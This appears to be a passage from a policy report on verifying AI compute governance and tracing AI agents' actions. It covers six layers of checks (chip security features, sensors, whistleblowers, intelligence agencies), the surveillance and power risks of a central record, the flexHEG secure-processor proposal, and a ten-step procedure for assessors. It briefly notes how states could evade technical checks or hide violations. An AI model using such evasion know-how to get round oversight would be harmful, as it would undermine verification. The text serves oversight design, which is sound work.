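Baker and colleagues deal with weak links by using six layers of checks. Inspectors would have to establish that a state describes its declared computing truthfully, that this computing follows the rules, that known data centres have no undeclared uses, and that no hidden data centres exist. Each layer could help with all four tasks. The layers use security features in the chips, devices that read traffic between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

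Suppose each layer has a 60% chance of detecting a given violation. Three independent layers would detect it about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). But if only one of them covers hidden data centres, a state that cheats by building one faces only a 60% chance of detection. Layers of the same kind may also share a flaw. Whistleblowers are useful partly because they do not depend on the chips. The paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and it would be difficult to hide a violation from that many people. A small, carefully chosen group could keep the secret more easily, and automation may reduce the number of people involved. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it would not help trace one agent's edit.

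A complete joined record would create risks of its own:

- **Surveillance.** It could show which employee asked which model a question, when, and on whose machines. A government could use it to watch critics, and a competitor could learn what a company is developing.
- **Concentrated power.** Ansari cites warnings that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse chip registries. If the same system can also switch chips off, the states that control it gain power over every country that imports them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.
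- **A single target.** A thief who broke into a central database could learn where a laboratory keeps its weights and which accounts can reach them.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) proposes a way to avoid a central registry. A secure processor beside each AI chip would check every job against agreed rules, so nobody would need to track chips or inspect sites. But the memo does not cover the security of the assembly chain or of parts in transit, so a buyer would still need a custody record for the secure processors. The memo's target was convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, but in April 2026 Ansari still listed this kind of design among those without working prototypes.

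These risks are a stronger argument against a central record of what people do with models than against a registry of new chips, which needs only a serial number, an owner and a site. For requests and agents' actions, it is safer to leave the records with their holders and let an investigator link them one step at a time, with a contract or court order. The main drawback is delay. If six holders reply in turn and each takes five working days, the trace takes six weeks, which is longer than many logs are kept. Holders should therefore agree to preserve the relevant logs as soon as one of them reports an incident.

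### A procedure for an assessor

1. **Choose the question.** "Could someone steal the model?" and "Could we find out who told the agent to do this?" involve different links and need separate answers.
2. **List the holders and hand-offs.** Include repairers, resellers, backup suppliers and second agents. For each hand-off, write down the identifier and whether the record also contains the next one.
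3. **Trace real cases.** Pick past edits at random and follow each back as far as the question requires, noting where it stops and how long each join takes. If 20 traces all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.
4. **Check against outside records.** Compare each holder's entries with something it did not write, such as a bank statement, a delivery receipt or another company's log.
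5. **Draw the attack graph.** Mark the steps that several routes share and the routes that avoid the strongest defences.
6. **Look for shared causes.** Common ones are a signing key, an administrator, a supplier, a chip design or a deletion date on which several links depend.
7. **Estimate failure chances as ranges.** If the agent link could fail 5–30% of the time and the API link 5–15%, nobody yet knows which is weaker. More test traces may then be a better investment than a repair.
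8. **Compare losses.** Where a holder would lose much less than others from a failure, change its incentives through contract terms, audits or liability before relying on its promises.
9. **Rank the repairs.** Compare how much each reduces the overall risk per euro, and include later checks and extra identifiers as well as stronger links.
10. **Repeat the traces after the repair.** Do so again whenever a holder changes its owner, its supplier or the software that writes its records.
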